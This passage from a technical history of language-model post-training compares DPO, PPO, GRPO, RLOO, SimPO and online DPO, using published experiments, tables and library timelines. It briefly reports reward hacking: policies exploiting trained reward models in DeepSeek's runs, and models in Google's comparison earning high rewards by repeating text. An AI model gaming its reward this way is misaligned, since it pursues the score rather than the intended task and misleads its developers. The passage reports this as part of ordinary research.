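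DPO's low compute use can make up for this sensitivity, because a team can make more attempts. By the Allen Institute's measurements, one PPO run used as much machine time as 14 DPO runs. The Tülu 3 team did most of its preference experiments with DPO for this reason, including many tests of different data mixtures. A developer with a fixed budget may end up with a better model from DPO even if PPO would win after the same number of attempts. Meta's statement that DPO "performed better" could mean that it won after equal attempts or only within a fixed budget.

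### Gaps in the public record

All the models in this section have downloadable weights. Companies that keep their weights private publish much less about training, so public sources cannot show whether they reached the same conclusion as Meta. Lambert's 2023 remark was about what he had heard, and he could easily have missed private use of DPO.

Even open developers mostly describe the methods that went into the finished model. A company that abandoned DPO after a week, or never got PPO to run, has little reason to write about it. The more detailed accounts are also not fully independent of one another. The Allen Institute produced both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and Lambert, the lead author of *Tulu 3*, also wrote a book that recommends DPO as a starting point for most practitioners.

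These choices also came late, which limits what they can explain about DPO's spread. By mid-2024, when the accounts of Nemotron and Llama 3 appeared, DPO was already the usual method among open developers. Engineers at Meta and NVIDIA could draw on a year of others' experience with its settings and failures, much of it gained with TRL's trainer. They did not need the library to run DPO, but they may have benefited from what its users had learned.

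## GRPO: a reinforcement learning method that spread after DeepSeek-R1

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is harder to run than DPO because the policy has to generate new answers throughout training. It still became the usual method for training reasoning models, so ease of use doesn't fully explain which methods developers adopt. According to Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, early work on language models mostly used PPO, while recent reasoning research relies on GRPO.

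### Scoring answers against one another

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO in February 2024 as a cheaper variant of PPO. Instead of training a value model, GRPO has the policy answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the group's average:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r(i) is the score of answer i, A(i) is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

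Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the policy writes four answers, which end in 408, 408, 398 and 418. Only 408 is correct, so a program that checks the final number gives scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean score, 0.5, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. It then applies PPO's clipped update, which raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones.

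This is cruder than PPO's token-by-token credit. The answer ending in 398 may have the correct values for 340 and 68 and a mistake only in their sum, but its correct steps get the same −1 as the mistake. Those steps probably appear in the correct answers too, so the errors in credit tend to cancel over many samples.

If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant, DAPO, that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

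GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, and estimates it for each token as

π_ref / π − log(π_ref / π) − 1

GRPO's estimate is never negative, so its penalty, unlike PPO's, cannot turn into a bonus. For the comma in the earlier PPO example, where the log-ratio was −0.33, the estimate is 0.06.

### From DeepSeekMath to R1

Shao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They still used a trained reward model to score the answers, and they reported no PPO run for comparison. They found that training made the model's most common answer correct more often but did not raise the chance of getting at least one correct answer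 in many attempts, so GRPO seemed to bring out answers the model could already produce.

For most of the next year, GRPO had few prominent users outside DeepSeek. One was Alibaba, which used it to train Qwen2.5 and, like DeepSeek, used a reward model.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, which the company trained from a base model using GRPO, without SFT. Simple programs scored the answers on whether the final result was correct or the code passed its tests, and on whether the reasoning was inside the required tags. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the run of 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

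DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them in large runs and retraining them takes a lot of computing power. R1-Zero therefore needed neither of the extra models that made PPO demanding.

### Which came first, R1 or the trainer

Work on TRL's GRPO trainer had begun at least a week before DeepSeek released R1.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
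| February 2024 | The DeepSeekMath paper introduces GRPO |
| 13 January 2025 | A proposed GRPO trainer for TRL is open for review |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 28 January 2025 | Hugging Face announces Open-R1, an open reproduction of R1 |
| End of January 2025 | TRL's first release with a GRPO trainer |
| February 2025 | Axolotl adds GRPO |

The January 13 date comes from developers' comments in an archive on Hugging Face. Two days later Gallouédec, who contributed the trainer, worked through the objective in a comment. DeepSeekMath updates the policy once per batch, so ρ is 1 for every token, and the advantages in each group add up to zero. He concluded that the objective only held the policy close to the reference model. His conclusion holds for the objective's value but not for its gradient, because a change in a token's probability still changes ρ. The loss in a GRPO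 run can therefore be near zero while the model learns normally.

TRL's developers may have started on the trainer because interest in reasoning models had been growing since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. R1's release can't have been the reason.

R1 probably contributed to GRPO's spread. Hugging Face announced Open-R1 eight days after R1's release, and Axolotl added GRPO within weeks. TRL's GRPO trainer also received far more work than its DPO and RLOO trainers. In the change list for TRL 0.16, from spring 2025, Hugging Face names GRPO in more than 20 entries, DPO in two and RLOO in none.

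### RLOO, which had a trainer first

Like GRPO, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers per prompt and needs no value model. According to Safety CLI's copy of the TRL 0.9.3 release notes, the method came from Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere. Their paper dates from the same month as DeepSeekMath. TRL had an RLOO trainer by mid-2024, more than six months before it had one for GRPO.

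RLOO compares each answer with the average of the *other* answers in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. With four answers and scores of 1 or 0, the two methods give these advantages:

| Correct answers | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.33 | −1.00 |

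The columns differ mainly because of GRPO's division, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* warns that this may bias training based on question difficulty, and TRL 0.16 added an option to turn the division off. Without it, GRPO's advantages for a group of four are exactly three quarters of RLOO's. Lambert's *Lecture 4* shows the code for the two calculations side by side, and each takes only a few lines.

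GRPO and RLOO are so similar mathematically that it is hard to attribute GRPO's greater popularity to a better algorithm. RLOO was simpler than PPO and had a trainer early, but in January 2025 Gallouédec was willing to make changes that would break existing RLOO programs because the trainer was recent. He presumably expected to upset few people. RLOO was not associated with a model like R1. It was also at a disadvantage because it was proposed for RLHF, and developers who wanted preference training in 2024 already had an easier option in DPO.

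### What the trainers left to the user

By the earlier count for 7-billion-parameter models, GRPO with a reward model needs 98 GB of memory, compared with 168 GB for PPO. Replacing the reward model with a program that checks answers reduces this to 84 GB, the same as DPO. Developers who also drop the KL penalty don't need a reference model, which reduces the total to 70 GB.

GRPO is harder to run than DPO, mostly because it generates text during training. With R1's settings, one training step requires 512 answers of up to 32,768 tokens each, or nearly 17 million tokens at most. Developers usually speed up generation with vLLM, an open-source program that needs its own copy of the policy. In the first version of TRL's GRPO trainer, vLLM also needed its own GPU.

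Users also had to supply a scoring function, and the published settings offered little guidance. The KL penalty coefficient β was 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1. The clipping range ε was 10 for R1, 50 times PPO's usual value, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold before clipping took effect. In February 2025 a TRL user reported on Hugging Face that training had become unstable with β at zero and that 0.001 was enough to prevent this. Other work, including *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the KL penalty.

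Libraries took over more of this work during 2025 and 2026. TRL 0.16 could reuse each batch for several updates, which its developers advertised as making GRPO six times faster. It could also train models with more than 70 billion parameters across several machines. In June 2025 Hugging Face explained how to run vLLM on the same GPUs as training. TRL 0.26, released that December, added training for models that use external tools, according to Hugging Face's release notes. In April 2026 Axolotl introduced an asynchronous version, which keeps generating answers while the policy trains, and reported steps up to 58% faster.

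A beginner's first GRPO run is now short. Hugging Face's example trains a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on a public set of math problems and checks the answers with a ready-made function. Developers whose tasks have no such function still have to write one, and a poorly written function may reward the wrong outputs. Most of these improvements came after GRPO had become popular, so they may explain why people kept using it but not why people started.

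### A striking result or a simpler algorithm

*Reasoning Curriculum* attributes the popularity of GRPO to GRPO's efficiency and the success of R1. These two reasons are hard to separate, but the evidence for each is different.

DeepSeek's comparison with PPO supports the first. It trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with both methods. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was 0.95, the default in most open-source programs, but nearly as well when λ was 1. *DeepSeek-R1* also explains that a value model struggles with long reasoning because it has to predict the final score from a partial answer, and the policy may later correct a mistake. Setting λ to 1 makes PPO rely on the final score, much as GRPO does. This is one experiment by the company that invented GRPO, but it showed no large performance advantage over well-tuned PPO. GRPO's advantage was that it needed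 less tuning and one fewer model.

Simplicity alone does not explain why GRPO spread when it did, because the method was just as simple in February 2024, when few people adopted it. Checkable answers did make GRPO simpler in practice, but they could also be used with other methods. The Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 on checkable answers with PPO in 2024, before R1 came out.

R1's success therefore explains the timing of GRPO's spread better than the method's simplicity does. Simplicity probably mattered earlier, inside DeepSeek, which says it devised GRPO to simplify PPO and reduce the computing resources it needs. DeepSeek then trained R1 with GRPO, and other developers copied what had worked. If DeepSeek had used PPO with λ at 1, many of them might well have copied that instead, though fewer would have had the computing resources to do so.

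Developers who wanted to reproduce R1 had little reason to choose DPO just because it was easier to use, since R1's reasoning had come from reinforcement learning. Ease of use still mattered, but only when choosing among methods that could reproduce that reasoning.

### DPO's place after GRPO

GRPO replaced PPO more than it replaced DPO. A copy of TRL's README from about August 2025, preserved by ecosyste.ms, listed SFT, PPO and DPO as the library's main methods. By version 1.11.0, in 2026, Hugging Face had changed PPO to GRPO in that list and kept DPO. Axolotl lists DPO, KTO and ORPO under preference tuning and GRPO under reinforcement learning. NVIDIA maintains both GRPO and DPO in its NeMo RL library and extended low-memory LoRA training to both in the same release.

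Developers of recent models similarly use DPO and reinforcement learning for different tasks. Olmo 3 was trained with DPO before reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 and Ministral 3 were trained with forms of DPO afterwards. GRPO suits mathematics and code because a program can check the results. Training a model to write a letter of condolence in the right tone still depends on people's preferences, or on a model that has learned them, because no program can check the tone.

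GRPO can also use a reward model trained on preference data, as it did for Qwen2.5, so it overlaps with direct preference optimization. For the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and another for safety on 106,000 labelled answers. It used these preference rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the policy to exploit the reward models.

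## Controlled comparisons of DPO with PPO and with its successors

The first large tests of DPO against carefully tuned PPO came out in the spring of 2024, about six months after Zephyr, and PPO did better in most of them. Developers had already adopted DPO by then, so the tests can't explain why they did, but they help show whether it was the better method. Comparisons with KTO, ORPO and GRPO came later.

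### Answers outside the preference data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, start with a theoretical objection: DPO's loss puts no direct limit on answers that are missing from the preference data. In their example, a model can give three answers. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the data consists of one pair in which A beats B. If the policy's probabilities for A and B are a and b, the loss is

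loss = log( 1 + (b / a)^β )

The loss is lowest when b is zero, whatever a is. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, although nobody ever rated C as good. PPO cannot produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never writes. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that the policies PPO can reach by fully optimising a learned reward are a proper subset of those that minimise DPO's loss.

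The example depends on the reference model giving C a probability of exactly zero, which real language models never do. If C had even a small probability, a reward model trained only on A and B might score C highly, and PPO could then favor C too. In practice, the methods differ because PPO starts to generate C as it becomes more likely during training, and the KL penalty then counts against it. DPO never generates C, so its training doesn't respond to the increase. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, both the reward model and DPO overrated some answers outside the data, but PPO's policy still gave those answers low probabilities, while DPO raised one of them from 11% to 23%.

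### PPO's results in dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and preferred the safer answer unless both were safe. The SFT model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%. Much of DPO's deficit arose because the SFT model had learned from data that didn't match the answers in the pairs. When the team first ran SFT on the dataset's safe answers, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised this to 80.8%, and removing pairs with two safe answers raised it to 95.8% but made the answers much less helpful.

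The team also trained the same base model on Anthropic's dialogues. A reward model not used in training scored the answers, and GPT-4 compared them with those of the SFT model. In the table, iterative DPO trains in rounds on pairs of answers that the model has written and a reward model has labelled.

| Method | Reward score | Wins, ties and losses against SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29, 37, 34 |
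| DPO | 0.611 | 53, 31, 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54, 33, 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58, 29, 13 |

In a direct comparison, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If GPT-4 judged only 100 pairs, a gap of that size could be due to chance. RRHF's poor result is some evidence that developers lost little by ignoring it in 2023.

PPO's largest advantage was in programming, where the team trained Code Llama and could check each program by running it. For APPS, a set of programming problems, the table shows the share solved within five attempts. On the harder CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten.

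| Code Llama 34B | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | | | 0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

PPO scored 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, a larger system from DeepMind. But PPO's advantage depended on model size, and with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama it did slightly worse than SFT on APPS.

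A score of zero suggests that the DPO run broke down, and Xu and colleagues report that the model wrote many meaningless snippets. The model was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not on its own attempts. With such pairs, DPO can make even the chosen answer less likely, and the paper's loss lacks the SFT term that Meta and NVIDIA added to prevent this. The result is a good reason to be cautious about using plain DPO on code, but it is weak evidence of how well DPO can perform at its best.

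### Three changes to PPO

PPO did not work well on code at first either. With a batch size of 64 and none of the changes below, it cut the introductory APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues made three changes, one after another:

| PPO version | APPS, introductory | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.0% | 0.706 |
| With normalized advantages | 38.1% | 0.716 |
| With a larger batch as well | 42.3% | 0.716 |
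| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | 0.718 |

Normalizing the advantages rescales them within a batch, so that a few extreme rewards do not dominate the update. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the sampled answers. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the policy can move further from its starting point than it could with a fixed reference.

A developer who tried the baseline on code would have concluded that PPO makes models worse. On dialogue, the same baseline already scored higher than DPO, and all three changes together added only 0.012. The common reply that PPO wins only after heavy tuning therefore holds for the programming tests but much less for the dialogue test. However, the team already had a working PPO program, so these runs don't measure how hard it was to get one working.

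### Data, reward models and prompts

In June 2024, Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a broader comparison that found smaller differences. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model and, for each of five datasets, trained one model with DPO and another with PPO. They trained the reward model for PPO on the same preference pairs they used for DPO. They then averaged each model's results over 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

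| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The SFT model scored 56.8. PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. Its largest lead was 2.9 points in coding, and it trailed DPO by 2.5 points in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on that data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO.

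The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. With UltraFeedback, choosing answers by their average rating on separate qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, gave 61.0, while choosing them by a single overall rating gave 60.3. That small change had about the same effect as switching to PPO. A developer with limited time in 2024 would have gained more from looking for good data than from replacing DPO.

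The study also tested the objection that PPO needs an unusually good reward model. PPO did not need one in the main comparison, where the reward model had 13 billion parameters, like the policy, and was trained on the same labels as DPO. Moving to a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO's UltraFeedback average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain was in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%, while general chat hardly improved. When the prompts also came from the mathematics test's own training set, the larger reward model raised accuracy to 62%, compared with 46% for SFT.

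PPO could still make a model worse. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO with the large reward model scored 65.8. (The study's text has DPO ahead, but its table has PPO ahead.) But when the team added more mathematics and coding prompts to the same PPO setup, the average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. The same change had lowered the Llama 2 version's average by only 0.4 points.

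### Comparing at equal cost

Neither study compared the two methods with the same computing budget, so a developer could accept both results and still prefer DPO. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) set out to improve PPO in *DPO Meets PPO*, but they concede that getting PPO's best performance takes effort and resources that open developers often lack.

The Tülu 3 team found that one PPO run took 14 times as much machine time as a DPO run. If DPO runs with different settings vary around their average with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 14 runs would be about 0.85 points above the average, more than PPO's lead of 0.7 in the Allen Institute's tests. This assumes that the developer can tell which run is best and that a single PPO run is enough. Running DPO many times also would not help much with competitive programming, where PPO's lead was far larger than half a point.

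The Allen Institute's use of DPO in Tülu 3 fits this reasoning. Five months after reporting that PPO was better, the institute chose DPO for the model's preference stage, largely to save resources.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that DPO and PPO can also work together. They first train a model with DPO, then use its log-ratio for each token as a reward in PPO. This addresses a weakness of ordinary PPO, where nearly all of the reward arrives at the last token. Their version scored 7.5 points higher than ordinary PPO on AlpacaEval 2 and matched it with an eighth of the data. But it needs at least as many computing resources as PPO, so it is of little use to someone who chose DPO to save them.

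According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks if developers tune it carefully and sample from the current policy.

### Online and semi-online DPO

Online versions of DPO keep its loss but train on new answers from the current policy, as PPO does. Testing them can therefore show how much of PPO's lead over DPO comes from training on those answers.

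The example with answers A, B and C suggests why fresh answers should help. Once the policy begins to write C, an online program samples it, and a judge compares it with A. If the judge prefers A, the two answers form a new preference pair with C rejected, and training on that pair with the ordinary DPO loss lowers the probability of C again.

Evidence for this appeared soon after Zephyr. In December 2023, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reported that a version of DPO with newly collected answers beat offline DPO, according to both a separate reward model and GPT-4. It also lost less of its advantage on unfamiliar prompts than offline DPO did. Developers who read the paper could have switched to online DPO while DPO was still new to most of them. Few did at first, perhaps because online DPO required a reward model or another judge, which DPO had just allowed them to do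 without.

In the Xu study, four rounds of iterative DPO on the safety data raised the share of safe answers to 99.9%, slightly above PPO, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's. On code, iterative DPO did worse than the SFT model. One reason may be that the SFT model often failed to write any correct program for a problem, and the team then used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. Those pairs had the same mismatch that the new answers were supposed to remove.

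A more direct test, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (June 2025), compared offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Online DPO and GRPO, which both train on fresh answers, performed about equally well, and both did significantly better than offline DPO. This suggests that most of offline DPO's disadvantage on these tasks comes from its old data rather than its loss.

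The same study tested a compromise, semi-online DPO, in which a copy of the policy generates the answers. This copy is updated only periodically, so the answers are always slightly out of date. The method performed nearly as well as fully online training, and it is easier to run efficiently because generation and training do not have to wait for each other at every step.

Semi-online DPO still needs a judge and a text generator, so the finding is more useful to laboratories that already have both, such as those that developed Ministral 3 and Apertus 1.5, than to someone with one GPU and a downloaded dataset.

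### Equal tuning for each method

Many comparisons favor whichever method the researchers know best. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google tried to prevent this by giving every algorithm the same number of attempts. They tested about 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. For each algorithm, they consulted its inventors, chose three settings to vary, and tried every combination of three values per setting. The models were 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma, and the tasks were Reddit summaries and Anthropic dialogues.

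The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred the best version of each method to the SFT model. REINFORCE is the basic reinforcement learning method that PPO builds on, and here it uses a baseline to reduce noise.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
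| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

This reverses the 2024 studies' ranking of DPO and PPO, for at least two possible reasons. First, the DPO in this table is an online version, so it had fresh answers, which only PPO had in the earlier tests. Second, the team varied PPO's learning rate, KL penalty weight and sampling temperature, none of which is among the three changes that fixed PPO's poor results in the programming tests. Trying nine or even 27 combinations of the wrong settings may be no better than trying one. An equal tuning budget is fair in that it shows what each method gives a developer who tries a fixed number of obvious settings, but it is a weaker test of what each can do at its best.

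SLiC's answers were no better than the SFT model's, so software alone does not seem to explain why DPO prevailed over it in 2023. KTO also performed clearly worse than DPO, although Hugging Face was then about to make KTO a candidate for TRL's stable tier.

With only 200 prompts per comparison, gaps of less than about nine points could be chance. DPO's lead over PPO is slightly larger than that, but its differences from GRPO are not. The judge also agreed with the correct preferences only 70% of the time, and some models earned high rewards by repeating the same text. The ranking came out in November 2025, ten months after DeepSeek-R1, so it cannot have caused GRPO's spread.

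### SimPO's loss

SimPO, one of the methods that Tülu 3's developers tried, has the most contradictory results of DPO's successors. Meng, Xia and Chen introduced it in 2024 with this loss:

loss = −log σ( β · log π(chosen) / tokens(chosen) − β · log π(rejected) / tokens(rejected) − γ )

The margin γ is the minimum gap between the two answers' scores. SimPO compares the answers as RRHF did in 2023, but adds the margin and uses a smoother loss. Like ORPO, it trains with one model in memory. TRL supports SimPO, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers can select it by name as a loss option.

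Dividing by length needs a much larger β, as in length-normalized DPO. The next table uses the pair from the DPO section, with 30 tokens in the chosen answer and 40 in the rejected one, and sets γ to 0.5.

| | Start | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer, average per token | −1.50 | −1.40 | −1.67 |
| Rejected answer, average per token | −1.45 | −1.50 | −1.75 |
| SimPO loss with β at 5 | 1.14 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
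| SimPO loss with β at 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With β at 5, SimPO's loss is lower in the first case, where the chosen answer became more likely, than in the second, where it became less likely. DPO's loss was higher in the first case. With β at 0.1, the usual value for DPO, SimPO's loss is nearly the same in all three columns. The chosen answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's, on average, to reach the margin. Training therefore keeps pushing every pair apart with nearly full force, including pairs the model already gets right.

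*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes α-DPO, one attempt to reduce sensitivity to β and γ by blending the losses of SimPO and DPO.

### Twenty variants of DPO

By 2026 researchers had published dozens of losses that they said improved on DPO, each tested with its own models and data. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented many of them in one program and held everything else as constant as possible. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also took the main test from it. The roughly 240 runs cost about $705 in total GPU time.

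In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other losses, running each with five random seeds. These are the results for losses that appear elsewhere in this history:

| Loss | Average accuracy | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 |
| Hinge | 49.9% | +0.1 |
| DPO | 49.8% | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 |

Of the 19 alternatives, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. The hinge loss nearly tied with DPO, which agrees with Google's 2023 experiment, where a hinge loss with a reference model did almost as well. The near tie also suggests that TRL users lost little by ignoring the hinge option.

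The absence of a winner is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 19 comparisons, about one would pass the ordinary 5% threshold by luck, so Li divided the threshold by 19. ORPO's gain had a p-value of 0.013, which is below 0.05 but above the stricter limit of 0.0026. Li states that five seeds gave an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which looks far too optimistic. DPO's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If a rival varied as much, the true difference would have to be seven to eight points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment can rule out a very large improvement on DPO, but ORPO may well have been a few points better on this test.

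The seeds were also less independent than intended. Li discovered afterwards that the program had put the training data in the same order whatever the seed, and that 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with exactly the same training loss every time. After fixing the problem, Li repeated a smaller comparison at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds per method. The ranking of SFT, DPO, KTO and SimPO stayed the same, but DPO's accuracy dropped from 51.2% to 49.1%.

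SimPO's failure may come from its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, the values in the last row of the SimPO table, and the same learning rate for every method. Li calls the variants' settings published defaults and argues that tuning probably wouldn't change the conclusion. That may be right for most of the losses, but the arithmetic is a reason to doubt it for SimPO. Tülu 3's developers had also found SimPO worse than their SFT model, in two attempts.

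### Rankings that change with model size

Li's other experiment compared eight methods on models of different sizes. SGRPO, in the last row, is a version of GRPO.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
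| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | | |

SimPO ranked last at the three smaller sizes but first at 7 billion parameters, so a developer who tested the methods only on a small model would have rejected it. However, its lead over DPO at the largest size is only two points on 1,319 problems, which is within the margin of error, and Li did not repeat these runs with working seeds. The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, but that probably does not explain the change in rank, because LoRA made little difference in a check at 3 billion parameters.

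Much of the movement comes from how answers are formatted. The odd drop at 3 billion parameters occurs because the test counts an answer only if the model presents it in the expected form. A looser rule, which looks for a number anywhere in the text, gives that model 62.9% before any training. At 7 billion parameters, the looser rule lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points to 80.9% and raises SFT's by 3.9 points to 80.3%, which reduces SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to 0.6.

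GRPO's advantage is similarly narrow. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K, though it took about six times as long to train as SFT. On MATH, which consists of harder competition problems, SFT and the four other trained methods in the table all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. On three tests of general reasoning, their scores were within half a point of one another. At half a billion parameters, SGRPO did slightly worse than DPO, probably because a model that small rarely writes a correct solution to learn from. Li did not run SGRPO at the larger sizes, where developers use GRPO most.

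These results all come from one family of models and one kind of training problem, with automatically generated preferences. But Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about DPO's variants in a very different setting, imitating individual users' writing styles. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, they found plain DPO more stable and more effective than its variants for this task.

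### How easy DPO is to tune

DPO's reputation for being easy rests partly on the success of Zephyr's settings, which Tülu 2's developers reused on models up to ten times larger. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues give reason for caution in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β. They ran everything in TRL, so their results apply to the library that most DPO users use.

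At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which corresponds to the best model winning 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's total improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3%. The worst combinations made the model worse than the SFT model, and this could have happened without any error message.

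Good settings did not carry over reliably to new data. The team compared nine combinations on a preference dataset from Olmo 3 and on UltraFeedback. At 0.6 billion parameters, the same combination was best on both. At 8 and 14 billion, the combination that was best on the Olmo data was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. Good settings also did not carry over reliably between model sizes. On chat tests, the rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were similar, as were those from 4 to 14 billion, but rankings tended to differ between the two groups. On the average of all 11 tests, the best combination at 1.7 billion was the worst at 4 billion.

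These results are consistent with Zephyr's, because a recipe can beat SFT on several models and still be far from the best choice for any of them. Beating SFT was enough for Tülu 2. The study's best settings were quite different from Zephyr's. On the Olmo data, a β of 0.01 gave the best overall average at every size. That is a tenth of the value in Zephyr's recipe and the lowest one tested, so an even lower value might have done better.

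The loss on held-out pairs, which developers can watch most easily, turned out to be a poor guide. On a scale where 0 is the best combination and 1 the worst, choosing by this loss gave an average result of 0.53 over all the tests, about what a random choice might give. Part of the problem is that β appears in the loss, so losses from runs with different values of β are not comparable. But even among runs with the same β, a lower loss sometimes went with better scores and sometimes with worse ones. There was a hint of this in Zephyr's 2023 log, where the held-out loss rose well above its starting value while the benchmark scores improved. PPO's reward has the same problem, so developers still had to test their models properly whichever method they used.

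The best setting also depends on the test. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 4e-7 worked best on chat tests, while a rate five times higher worked best on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Settings that did well on one chat test usually did well on the others, but this was often not true of the knowledge and reasoning tests.

Each combination had only one run, so some of the reversals may be noise, and two datasets are too few to show how common such reversals are. The team also did not tune PPO in the same way, so it is unclear whether DPO is less sensitive than PPO. DPO at least takes less machine time to tune, since by the Tülu 3 measurement all nine DPO runs would take less than one PPO run. Mahadik and colleagues found that for most sizes, the order of the combinations after 30% of training was close to the final order, so a developer can stop the weaker runs early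 and use the remaining machine time for the promising ones.
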